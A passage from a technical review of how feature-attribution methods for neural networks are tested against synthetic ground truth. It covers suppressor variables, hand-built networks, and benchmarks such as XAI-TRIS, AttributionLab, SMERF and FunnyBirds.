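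Brain researchers still use the transformation. For instance, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts its decoders' weights into activation patterns, since a decoder may give weight to a source with no relevant signal only because it helps cancel noise.

Kindermans and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in 2018. They showed that for a linear model, gradient methods and LRP reduce to the weight vector, so they have the same problem with suppressors. Their alternatives, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, estimate a pattern for every unit from the training data. PatternNet passes the patterns backwards through the network in place of the weights, and PatternAttribution passes back each weight multiplied by its pattern value. In the two-feature case, both assign zero to $x_2$.

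### The same problem with 64 pixels

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tests the methods on images of 8×8 pixels. Each image is the sum of three parts: a signal pattern whose sign depends on the label, a distractor pattern whose strength is random, and correlated noise. The signal occupies the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor occupies the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore has no link to the label, but a classifier can use it to remove the distractor from the signal in the upper left.

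They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were nearly perfect at the highest strength. They scored each map by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen important pixel gets a higher value than a randomly chosen unimportant one. A random map scores 0.5.

LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. The activation pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to a perfect score, as did FIRM, a related measure based on the average output for each value of a feature. Permutation importance and LRP gave much less importance to the lower left corner, which contains only signal, than to the upper right, which contains only distractor. The precision of the methods that highlight suppressors dropped significantly in a second experiment, where the signal appeared only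 in the upper left and the distractor covered it completely.

The activation pattern succeeds partly because it estimates the same signal pattern that defines the correct answer here. A weakness of PatternNet and PatternAttribution is that their maps for a single image closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the image, which suggests that the maps mostly describe the training data.

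The classifiers are linear, so their weights show directly which pixels they use, and they do use the upper right corner. A gradient map that highlights this corner therefore describes the classifier correctly, even though the corner has no link to the label in the data.

### The case for requiring a link to the label

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a method should give a feature non-zero importance only if that feature is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property and regard it as necessary, though not sufficient, for most of the purposes for which people want an explanation.

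One example is a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model corrects for age, and an attribution method then reports age as important. A doctor may conclude that age is a risk factor for the disease, and a scientist looking for new causes or a patient looking for something to change would be misled in the same way. A doctor who knows that age is not a risk factor may instead distrust a model that is working well.

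The same ambiguity affects the search for shortcuts. In Decoy MNIST, the grey patch revealed the digit during training. A different patch might record only the scanner's settings, which a network could use to correct the digit's brightness. A map could highlight both patches equally. *Feature salience* (2026) makes this point about watermarks, and concludes that feature attributions alone can't distinguish a watermark that acts as a suppressor from one that acts as a shortcut.

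### The case for showing what the network uses

The classifier relies on $x_2$. Without it, accuracy falls from 96.9% back to 86.8%. If a map left the lawn blank, a user would wrongly expect covering the lawn to make no difference.

Sundararajan and colleagues formalized this view as an axiom called sensitivity. If an input and the baseline differ in only one feature but get different outputs, that feature must receive non-zero attribution. Moving $x_2$ from 0 to 1 while $x_1$ stays at 0 changes the score by −0.711, so the axiom requires a non-zero attribution for $x_2$. The statistical association property requires that attribution to be zero, so no method can satisfy both on this example.

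The activation pattern also describes the model poorly. It gives $x_2$ a value of zero for the first classifier, which needs $x_2$, but a value of $c s_1 s_2$, or 0.506, for a cruder classifier with weights $(1, 0)$, which ignores $x_2$. The second value is not zero because $x_2$ varies with the noise that the cruder classifier fails to remove. This value also violates the statistical association property, which the pattern satisfies for the first classifier only because that classifier is optimal.

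### Two questions with different answers

Much of the dispute is about what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Haufe and colleagues doubt that a model which subtracts a feature to become independent of it can be said to base its decision on that feature. In the simplest example, the output is $x_1 - x_2 = z$, whatever the noise. A passing cloud that darkens both the coat and the lawn leaves the score unchanged, but editing the photograph to darken only the lawn changes it.

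One intervention changes the light in the scene and shows that the network's answer doesn't depend on the light. The other changes the pixels that the network receives and shows that the answer depends on the lawn pixels, given the coat. The two results are compatible, but a single number for the lawn's importance can't express both.

Haufe and colleagues object that the second kind of change produces unnatural inputs, such as a sunlit coat beside a lawn in deep shade. This is the out-of-distribution problem again, and a good reason not to read too much into the size of the effect. But the model still gives $x_2$ weight, and anyone can read that weight from the model without changing an input.

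The choice of method depends on what someone needs to know. The 2014 paper illustrates this with two medical cases. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a function originates, and a channel that only helps to cancel noise would badly mislead the surgeon. A brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient has to extract the signal as accurately as possible, so the noise channel is useful there. A developer who wants to know which inputs a model can do without needs a list that includes the suppressors. A regulator who finds a weight on sex in a hiring model needs to know whether the model uses sex to predict performance or subtracts its influence from another feature, and neither kind of map shows this.

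The two camps disagree less than their terminology suggests. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the output can be useful for debugging, and Haufe and colleagues write that no single explanation can serve every user. A low score against the features linked to the label is good evidence that a method will mislead people who want to learn about the data, but it isn't evidence that the method misreports the network.

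### When no single feature is linked to the label

The rule also has a gap, because read strictly, it would make every feature unimportant in an XOR task like the one in XAI-TRIS. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example with two features, each of which has zero importance alone and non-zero importance once the other is known.

Suppressors still count as important if importance is redefined as a link to the label once other features are known. Given a coat pixel of a certain brightness, a darker lawn makes the pale breed more likely, because the brightness must have come from the coat and not the light. The coat pixel is a collider, an effect of two separate causes, and knowing an effect makes its causes informative about each other.

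An XOR feature and a suppressor can therefore look alike, since neither predicts the label alone but both improve prediction when combined with other features. They differ in their role in the process that generated the data. The designer of synthetic images knows that process, but anyone working with photographs would have to assume it.

Even the simple cases are harder to judge in real data, because a suppressor there will often have some weak link to the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues concede that its correct importance is then unclear. Nobody has a good estimate of how much suppressors distort explanations in practice, and the effect may differ widely between applications.

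### Removing suppressors from local explanations

For people who do want suppressors left out, Gjølbye and colleagues designed PatternLocal to apply the activation pattern around one image at a time. They illustrate it with an XOR problem in three features:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \quad x_2 = s_2 - d, \quad x_3 = d, \quad y = \mathrm{sign}(s_1 s_2)$$

In this example $s_1$ and $s_2$ are random signals, not standard deviations, and $d$ is noise. The best classifier computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$ and takes the sign. Up to a common factor, its gradient is $(s_2,\, s_1,\, s_1 - s_2)$. Where $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, this is $(-1, 1, 2)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ gets twice the magnitude of either other feature. PatternLocal instead gives a covariance, which for $x_3$ is the variance of $d$ times $(w_1 - w_2 + w_3)$ and is always zero.

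The proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but PatternLocal gives more weight to cases near the one it explains, and features are much less correlated within a small neighbourhood. If all three sources have variance 1 and the neighbourhood is a Gaussian of standard deviation 1, the attributions at the same point become proportional to $(-1, 1, 1)$. The suppressor's share is smaller than before but still as large as each of the others. The method needs a wide neighbourhood to cancel the noise, which makes the explanation less local.

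Gjølbye and colleagues changed the background of the XAI-TRIS XOR task in steps from white noise to smoothed noise. As the noise became more correlated, PatternLocal stayed stable while the other methods got worse. This supports the claim that PatternLocal's advantage comes from handling suppressors. However, when the shapes could move and rotate over smoothed noise, the two edge filters matched or beat PatternLocal.

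The numerical results come from a harder test, on a dataset of real brain scans to which its creators had added artificial lesions. The label depends on whether the lesions are compact or irregular. PatternLocal and LIME worked on patches of the scan instead of single pixels. In the table, "distance" is the earth mover's distance itself and "misplaced" is the share of importance that falls outside the lesions, so lower is better for both.

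| Method | Distance, full map | Misplaced, full map | Distance, values above 0.9 | Misplaced, values above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

On full maps, PatternLocal barely improves on LIME and does worse than both Integrated Gradients and the Laplace filter. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that only the strongest values matter to a reader. With a cut-off at 0.9, PatternLocal has the smallest distance, but 83% of its importance lies outside the lesions, against 54% for Integrated Gradients. The figure for Integrated Gradients varies widely between scans (standard deviation 0.43), so its few strong values sometimes fall inside the lesions and sometimes outside. PatternLocal's figure is high partly because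 its patches are coarse, and a patch that contains a lesion usually contains healthy tissue too.

In these results, PatternLocal clearly improves on LIME when a reader looks only at the strongest regions, but its advantage over gradient methods is in doubt. PatternLocal also depends on aligned images. In brain scans, the same position shows roughly the same tissue in every patient, so a covariance at that position is meaningful. In photographs of dogs, the same position may show an ear in one picture and grass in the next, and Gjølbye and colleagues warn that the method may fail on such images.

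## Does knowing how the data were made tell us what the network uses?

Knowing how the data were made does not by itself tell us what the network uses. A researcher who wrote the drawing program knows which features determine the label, but a network trained on the pictures may produce the right labels using other features. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that recognises squares without error. It might use the whole square, the straight sides or just the corners, and its accuracy would be the same. Many models can be equally accurate while relying on different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect.

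### Two patches that always agree

Suppose every image in a dataset has 10×10 pixels and contains two 2×2 patches in the same rows, one six columns to the right of the other. Both patches have the value +1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0, and all other pixels are noise. Write $L$ and $R$ for the average values of the left and right patches. A network can compute

$$S = aL + (1-a)R$$

and label the image by the sign of $S$. Since $L = R$ in every image, the label is right for any value of $a$. A million more images from the same program would not narrow $a$ down. The training procedure settles it instead. For example, a penalty on the squares of the weights favours $a = 1/2$, while a penalty on their absolute sizes is equally low for every $a$ from 0 to 1.

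Now suppose training ends at $a = 1$, so the network reads only the left patch. Its gradient map marks the four pixels of that patch and nothing else, which is exactly right. But a mask of the data truth covers all eight pixels. These are the scores against that mask, using the three XAI-TRIS formulas:

| Map | Precision | IMA | EMD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left patch only (what the network uses) | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
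| Right patch only (what it ignores) | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Both patches | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Measured by precision, the correct map, which marks only the patch the network uses, appears half wrong. A map of the other patch scores the same, and a map of both patches scores higher, even though half the pixels it marks don't affect the network's answer.

Changing only one patch could test which one the network uses, but the patches always vary together in the training images. The altered image would therefore be out of distribution, and a real network's response to it could be an artefact.

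Zhang and colleagues trained a network to show that it can ignore a feature built into the data. One class had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge, and the other had a disc in the centre and another near the lower right. After training, they cut each picture in two to test the objects separately. The network labelled the edge objects with 100% accuracy and the central objects with 50%, so they concluded that it ignored the centre completely. But there was only one training image per class, so 50% means one right answer out of two. A network that used the centre a little but was biased towards one class would get the same result. The experiment shows that a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a network uses every intended feature, but not how often networks ignore one.

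### Pitfalls first listed for graphs

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued systematically against judging explanations by comparing them to ground truth. They studied graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by edges, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In the usual test data, a small motif, such as a "house" (a square with a triangle on top), is hidden in a random graph, and an explanation scores well if it includes the motif. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, sets out the pitfalls they found, each of which has a counterpart in images.

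**Bias term.** A network that has to tell motif A from motif B can detect only B and answer "A" by default. No explanation of an "A" answer can then identify motif A, because the network never used it. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) describes a graph network that learns to recognise a house and treats a ring of nodes as "not a house". An image network could do the same in the RIGID task of XAI-TRIS, where a T or an L appears anywhere in the picture. If it detects only a T and answers "L" when there is none, its evidence for an L is the absence of a T everywhere in the picture, but $F^+$ contains only the pixels of the L.

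**Redundant evidence.** A network may need only part of the motif to classify an image. If it can recognise a house by the triangle alone, we can't expect an explanation to mark the whole house. The square and its corners raised the same problem, which is probably the most common pitfall in images because many pixels in a drawn shape carry the same information.

Marking a node's nearest neighbours can score well on some graph benchmarks without using any knowledge of the network. Chaszczewicz cites a later comparison in which such simple baselines almost always beat purpose-built explanation methods on the original house-type data. Edge filters are a similar baseline for images, which is why Clark and colleagues included them.

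If the network performs poorly, that may be why an explanation is bad. The architecture can also force the network to process parts of the input outside the motif. For example, an image network that averages blocks of pixels in its first layer can't separate a pixel on the edge of a shape from a background pixel in the same block. Requiring a minimum accuracy, like the 80% that Clark and colleagues use, guards against poor performance but not against this effect of the architecture.

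Faber and colleagues recommended more carefully designed synthetic data rather than a return to deleting parts of the input. When either of two motifs is enough for a class, deleting one can make it look unimportant even though the network uses it, as with the dog's ear and snout. They built three new benchmarks, and no method succeeded on all three. Gradient methods had mixed results, and two methods made specially for graphs did not perform well.

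A later study that Chaszczewicz describes tried to follow their guidelines on further synthetic graphs. The best method changed from one dataset to the next, and methods that worked for some architectures failed for others. The cause might be the methods or the networks, and a mask drawn from the data can't show which.

### When high accuracy is informative

A network can reach excellent accuracy without learning the rule if another way of classifying the images is equally accurate. For many image sets, we can work out whether such an alternative exists.

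Take the LIN task of XAI-TRIS on white noise. The label shows in two shapes, and every pixel of them carries a little evidence under independent noise. Let $f$ be the share of the total evidence that a classifier draws on (the squared brightness of the shape, summed over the pixels it uses). The best accuracy it can reach is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(z\sqrt{f})$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal number falls below $t$. The ceiling of 92% at $f = 1$ gives $z \approx 1.4$. A network with 90.1% accuracy must therefore draw on at least about 84% of the evidence, and one with 87.9% on at least 69%. So in this task the mask is a reasonable approximation to the model truth, though a map could still leave out a fair number of pixels and be correct.

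This argument fails if the shapes are four times as strong, because the task becomes too easy. The accuracy ceiling is then practically 100%, but even a network that reads only one of the two shapes makes just one error in about 28,000 images, so two networks that both score 100.0% on a test set may use quite different pixels. In the two-patch example, the patches had no noise, so accuracy couldn't constrain $a$. If each patch had independent noise of equal strength, averaging them would give the best accuracy, and a network that read only the left one would make more errors.

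The labelling rule can also rule out the shortcuts. In the XOR task, the label depends on whether the T and the L have the same sign, so a network that reads only one of them can't do better than chance. A network that reaches 99.9% accuracy must therefore use something from both shapes, though it may use only a few pixels of each.

### A proof for independent features

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) tried to use a theorem to rule out a mismatch between the features that determine the label and those the model uses in *OpenXAI*, a library for testing explanations of tabular models. In their example of the mismatch, the label depends on features A and B, but feature C is correlated with A, and D with B. A trained model may base its predictions on C and D and still be very accurate, and a correct explanation of that model would fail a test that expects A and B.

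They make this criticism of earlier synthetic datasets, including XAI-Bench. The criticism applies to any test that takes its correct answer from the labelling rule, but not to the exact Shapley values that Liu and colleagues calculated.

Their own generator, SynthGauss, draws points in separate clusters. Within a cluster, every feature is normally distributed with variance 1 and independent of the others. A random mask decides which features count in that cluster (each has a 25% chance), random weights between −1 and 1 set how much they count, and the label is a function of the weighted sum. The theorem makes three assumptions:

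- the features are independent of one another;
- points in different clusters are much further apart than points in the same cluster;
- each cluster has a single correct explanation, meaning a set of influential features with a clear order of importance.

According to the theorem, under these assumptions the most accurate model trained on the data relies on the same top features as the labelling rule, in the same order, in every cluster. The proof is by contradiction. If the most accurate model used other features or another order, one could construct a more accurate model by using the rule's features in the rule's order.

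That last step has no derivation in the proof, but the patches show why it depends mostly on independence. Suppose the left-hand patch sets the label and the right-hand one varies independently. The patches then disagree in half of the images, and a network that uses the right-hand patch gets that half wrong. When features are independent, the training data already contain the comparisons that an experimenter would otherwise have to set up.

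The guarantee covers only the most accurate model. OpenXAI comes with two models, a logistic regression and a neural network. The logistic regression labels 81.76% of the synthetic points correctly, even though it has one set of weights for all inputs and so can't follow a different rule in each of ten clusters. The neural network reaches 90.32%. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) likewise object that the supposed truth may not match the imperfect models that training produces.

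The clusters cause a further difficulty. By default there are 20 features and ten clusters, and each cluster's centre lies 6 units out along its own axis. A model needs the feature on that axis to recognise which cluster a point belongs to, and so which rule applies, but the mask includes that feature only a quarter of the time. When the mask omits it, a method that compares the point with a distant baseline could correctly include the feature and be scored lower for it, while a gradient could correctly leave it out because it describes only a tiny neighbourhood around the point.

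Photographs break all three assumptions. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and so are whole objects. A dog with one pointed ear nearly always has two, and it often stands on grass. An image with independent pixels would look like static. Photographs of dogs also don't fall into separated groups with one labelling rule each, because pose, age and lighting vary continuously. There is seldom a single correct explanation, since the ears, the snout and the coat may each be enough to identify the breed. Even a drawn image set loses the guarantee if its background is smooth, because a suppressor variable can then help the best classifier.

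### Writing the network by hand

If training can't guarantee what a network uses, researchers can set its weights by hand instead. Zhang and colleagues did this for AttributionLab. In their main task, the network names the colour that covers the most pixels in an image with several patches of different colours on a background of one fixed colour.

The building block is the ReLU, a standard unit that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The unit

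$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

gives 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting two of these gives a detector for a single number:

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For $N = 127$, a pixel value of 126 gives 0 − 0 = 0, a value of 127 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and a value of 128 gives 1 − 1 = 0. To detect an orange with red, green and blue values of (255, 127, 0), the network adds the outputs of the three matching detectors, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 only if all three values match.

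Convolutional layers then add up the 1s for each colour, and a final block passes the counts on unchanged as class scores. One of these networks has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, while ResNet-8, a small standard image network, has 10 layers and 1,227,594.

The network only counts, so the model truth is known for every pixel. Each pixel of the winning colour raises the probability of that answer in the same way and by the same amount, each pixel of another patch lowers it, and the background has no effect. Zhang and colleagues scored maps with precision (the same formula as IMA), recall (how much of the true region the map covers) and the F1 score, which combines the two. The pass mark was an F1 score of 0.5.

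A method's settings often mattered as much as the choice of method. Integrated Gradients passed when its baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), and failed with the usual black, (0, 0, 0). A method that covers parts of the image one at a time had the same weakness. LIME's results depended on the program that divided the image into patches. It failed with one program, passed with a second at a pass mark of 0.5 but not 0.6, and passed at both marks with a third. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often failed to distinguish those that counted for the answer from those that counted against it. Grad-CAM is designed to show only the pixels that count in favour. It passed on those after Zhang and colleagues blurred the true mask to suit its coarse maps.

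They also used the network to evaluate three popular checks of explanation methods, all of which alter pixels. In one version of the network, extra channels respond to any colour outside the design and feed random amounts into the count, imitating a trained network's erratic behaviour on strange inputs. They ranked the explanation methods by how well they matched the known truth and by each check, then measured the rank correlation between the two orders (1 means the same order, 0 no relation).

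| Check | Without the erratic response | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

(Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and compares the change in the output with those pixels' total attribution.) Picard and colleagues had found the insertion test's rankings relatively steady, but the test had almost no relation to the truth once out-of-distribution inputs could disturb the network, so steadiness evidently isn't a sign of accuracy. The size of the effect in practice depends on whether random wiring is a fair imitation of a trained network, which nobody has established.

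### Small networks with one behaviour each

XAI-Units adapts the unit test from software engineering, which checks one small piece of behaviour at a time. It has seven generators of tabular data, two of images and one of text. Each tabular generator comes with a hand-written network that gives the correct output for all of its data and shows one kind of behaviour that might cause an explanation method to fail.

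In one pair, the value 0 carries meaning, as a heart rate of 0 does. Any method that multiplies a slope by the feature's value gives that 0 no importance. In another, a categorical feature switches the weight of a continuous one, so salary might count differently for young and old applicants. A third pair has features that add the same amount to the score of every class. Suppose two classes have scores of $2 + c$ and $1 + c$. The first gets a probability of 73% whatever $c$ is, so a correct explanation gives $c$ credit for the scores but not for the probability.

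Even a hand-written network doesn't always come with a correct set of attributions. Lee and colleagues list no true attributions for their general Boolean formulas, which combine AND, OR and NOT, or for a network whose slope jumps abruptly, even though they know the mechanism of both completely. The same difficulty arises with $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where people can agree on the function and still disagree about how much credit each input should get.

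Lee and colleagues ran common methods on these networks and found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of the methods. On a trained network, such an odd result could easily be mistaken for a quirk of the model.

The image sets in XAI-Units provide weaker evidence of what a network uses than the tabular sets, because only the tabular sets come with hand-written networks. The images show geometric shapes or dinosaurs on photographed textures, and a mask marks the foreground. Testing an explanation against that mask again requires assuming that a well-trained network uses the foreground and not the texture.

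Riccardo Guidotti's *Evaluating Local Explanation Methods on Ground Truth* (2021) replaced the neural network with generated transparent classifiers, such as sets of explicit rules, so the reason for each decision is known by design. This works well for testing methods like LIME that only need to query a classifier. It can't test a method that needs gradients or internal layers, because a set of rules has neither.

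AttributionLab doesn't cover transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent image classifiers, in which the processing of each part of the input can use information from every other part. Researchers have built transformers with a preset mechanism for a related purpose, which is to test methods that try to work out a network's internal steps. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues presented in 2023, compiles a short program, such as one that counts or sorts symbols, into transformer weights that carry it out. InterpBench, by Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024), instead trains transformers to follow a chosen program. During training, the researchers copy the activity of one internal part from one input to another and penalise the network unless its output changes as it would in the program. They also penalise the network if parts outside the program have any effect.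 The resulting weights are more like those of an ordinary trained network than Tracr's are, but the tasks mostly involve short strings of symbols, not pictures.

### The cost of certainty

We know for certain how a hand-written network works, but training may never produce such a mechanism. For example, the output of the number detector in AttributionLab rises in a straight line to 1 at the target value, then falls back to 0 one step later. A pixel of the target colour therefore sits exactly on the peak, where the slope changes from +1 to −1 and is undefined. Software reports one of the two slopes by convention, and a gradient map depends on that choice. Trained networks have kinks too, but an input rarely lands exactly on one, let alone in every relevant pixel. A gradient method could therefore do badly on the hand-written network for a reason that hardly matters in trained ones.

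Zhang and colleagues accept that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and they treat the test as one-sided. Most attribution methods are claimed to work for any network of a given type, so failure on one network disproves the claim, while a pass proves little. That reasoning is sound, but someone choosing a method for a trained classifier wants to know how often it fails on networks like that one, and a counterexample built by hand can't provide a rate.

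Maps for VGG16, a standard network trained on photographs, showed similar behaviour. Integrated Gradients again highlighted different objects with different baselines, and DeepSHAP again gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This is encouraging, but nobody knows which pixels VGG16 uses, so the maps can show that a method is unstable but not that it is wrong.

XAI-Units includes trained counterparts of its hand-written networks, which allow a more direct check of whether a method fails because of an odd choice of weights. If the method fails on both versions, the weights are unlikely to be the cause. If it fails only on the hand-written one, they are the first thing to check. But we don't know for certain what the trained network learned, so ranking methods for trained classifiers still requires measuring what each network uses or planting a feature that the network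 needs.

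## What have tests on drawn and rendered images found?

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, control which part of an image a network should use by giving it a question about the image. Their test uses CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and chooses one of 28 answers. A question about a different object in the same scene should produce a different saliency map, so an edge filter can't pass the test, because it gives the same map whatever the question.

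The network learned from CLEVR's 70,000 training scenes. For the test, Arras and colleagues rendered 10,000 new scenes, each with 3 to 10 objects placed at random. To find each object's pixels, they rendered every scene a second time with the lights off and a separate flat colour for each object. The methods explain unaltered images, so the out-of-distribution problem doesn't arise.

For 39,761 simple questions, the mask covers the one object that the question asks about. Arras and colleagues compare maps with masks using the same two formulas named precision and IMA in XAI-TRIS.

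Another 100,000 questions involve counting, comparisons or spatial relations and have no single correct mask. For example, one question singles out a small brown sphere and then refers to the other objects of the same size. Arras and colleagues offer three masks for it. The first covers only the sphere, the second adds the three other small objects, and the third also adds a large shiny cylinder. If all the objects covered equal areas, a map spread evenly over the four small ones would have an IMA of 0.25 against the first mask and 1 against the other two.

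For each of the ten methods and each score, Arras and colleagues report the best result over ten ways of merging the three colour channels into one map, and over several settings of the method. As with PatternLocal's tuning on XAI-TRIS, this selection isn't possible for photographs, so the results show each method's potential more than its usual performance. Some of the results contradict earlier comparisons on photographs. The mask is still a data truth, since the network may judge the sphere's material from a single bright reflection.

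### Shapes on "Where's Waldo?" pages

A newer test makes a similar assumption but uses much busier backgrounds. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) drew circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shapes vary randomly in colour, angle, size and position, and some are very small. All six classes share the same pool of backgrounds, and the test pages don't appear in training. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shapes.

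Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that highlighting any of the background is definitely an error, which goes a little too far. A network finds the edge of a red triangle by comparing the pixels on either side of it, so background pixels can act as suppressor variables.

They used the images mainly to test the checks that people apply when no mask exists. For ten explanation methods, they measured how closely each check's score tracked the similarity between map and mask. Average Drop, a common check that keeps only the highlighted parts of an image and measures how much confidence falls, tracked it worst. On photographs, it gave a good score to a map with the value 0.5 at nearly every pixel.

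Their own check, ARCC, followed the similarity best. It combines ROAD with a term for stability and a term that gives a higher score to maps that highlight less of the image. The last term probably helps on a dataset designed to include tiny shapes. On FunnyBirds, a set of rendered birds, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

### Checking which rule the network learned

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) tested whether the network had learned the intended rule before they scored any saliency map. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black 64×64-pixel images with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box (10×10 pixels) and a small box (4×4). The possible combinations, including no objects, make 12 groups of images. A rule gives each group its label, and a network trains on the labeled images.

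Suppose the correct answer is 1 if both boxes are present and 0 otherwise. If the network is right on nearly all new images from every group, then removing either box from an image with both changes its answer, and swapping the letter does not. Each of these groups also occurs in training, so the comparison needs no out-of-distribution images. It therefore shows which objects the network itself depends on, although nobody knows which pixels of a box it uses.

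Kim and colleagues used seven rules. In the two simple ones, the answer depends on one object. The other five are complex. Under one, the answer depends on the large box if the small box is present, and otherwise on the letter. The main score is equivalent to IMA with the objects that matter as the mask. A method passes on a group of images if its score exceeds 0.5.

Under the simple rules, most methods passed on average. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), Guided Backpropagation and a similar method did not. Only a version of DeepLIFT (which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image) passed on every group that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. Adding an irrelevant object to the image lowered the scores, even though the network's rule stayed the same.

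Every method scored lower under the complex rules. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely passed on average. The only method to pass on every group was a version of LRP, and only under the two-box rule. Many maps gave more importance to irrelevant objects than to relevant ones. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a user couldn't have told from its maps which rule the network followed. Two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16, showed the same pattern.

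Part of the fall may come from how SMERF defines a correct map. When the small box is absent, the label depends on the letter, and SMERF's definition is that only the letter should be highlighted. But the network's output must also depend on the rest of the image, because the small box could have been anywhere. The relevant region may even include the large box, which has to be distinguished from the small one. This can't explain the whole fall, because nearly all the methods also failed on some images under the two-box rule, where the label doesn't depend on anything being absent when both boxes are present.

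Kim and colleagues then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Every method now scored far below 0.5 on the worst group of images, even under the simple rules. The researchers regard scores on plain backgrounds as a rough upper limit for scores on more realistic images.

### Birds built from parts

SMERF establishes which objects can change the answer, but not how much each one matters. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth set out to measure this in *FunnyBirds* (2023). Each of their 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings on the same neutral body. They designed 4 kinds of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 9 of tail and 6 of wings, which allow 2,592 combinations, and picked 50 at random. A program renders the birds with random viewpoints, lighting and background objects. There are 50,000 training images and 500 test images, and a human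 expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

To find out how much the beak matters, render the same scene without the beak and see how far the network's score for the species falls. For a part $j$ of the image $x$, the importance is

$$g_j = S(x) - S(x \setminus j)$$

When the beak is removed, the program draws whatever was behind it. A beakless bird would normally be out of distribution, but Hesse and colleagues include birds with missing parts in the training set. Such a bird may fit several species, so its training label divides the probability equally among the species that have the remaining parts. If two species differ only in their beaks, the network should learn to give each 50% when the beak is missing.

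This produces a model truth measured on the trained network itself, so a part that the network ignores gets an importance of zero.

To compare a heat map with these measurements, Hesse and colleagues add up the map's values within each part. They then compute three scores:

- Correctness compares the order of the parts on the map with the order of the measured importances. A perfect order gets 1, and a random order gets 0.5 on average.
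- Contrastivity tests whether a map for a different species shifts to the parts that the bird shares with that species. Guessing would again give 0.5.
- Completeness tests whether the highlighted parts are enough to keep the network's answer, and whether removing them changes it. It also deducts points for highlighting a part whose removal lowers the network's score by less than 5%.

They averaged the three scores for 24 combinations of method and network. BagNet, a network that processes small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, came first with 0.90. A version of LRP for transformers came second with 0.87. Among the methods that work with any network, Integrated Gradients did best on average. Maps for VGG16 scored consistently higher than maps for ResNet-50, another standard network, and the ranking of some methods, including RISE, changed between networks.

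Correctness was a weak point for every method. The maps tended to highlight the areas that mattered but did not reliably show which mattered most.

Hesse and colleagues also tried photographs as backgrounds and textured body parts, and their results hardly changed, because the networks learned to ignore these distractions. This result is not directly comparable with the drop that Kim and colleagues found on stadium photographs, because the scores differ. SMERF penalizes a map for any importance on the background, while the correctness score in FunnyBirds compares the bird's parts only with one another, so clutter elsewhere in the map does not affect it.

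FunnyBirds can also test explanations that aren't heat maps, such as those from ProtoPNet, a network that explains its answer by matching patches of the image to patches from training images. The two patches touched the same body part in only 510 of 1,000 matches, and 26.3% of the patches from test images didn't touch any part of the bird.

### When either part is enough

The importance formula removes one part at a time. Suppose a network's score for a species is 1 if the beak, the wings or both are present, and 0 otherwise. The table compares this network with one that needs both parts to score 1.

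| The network needs | Fall without beak | Fall without wings | Fall without both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak or wings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Beak and wings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

As with the motifs in graphs, each part in the first row gets zero importance even though the network depends on the pair. In the second row, each part gets credit for the whole score.

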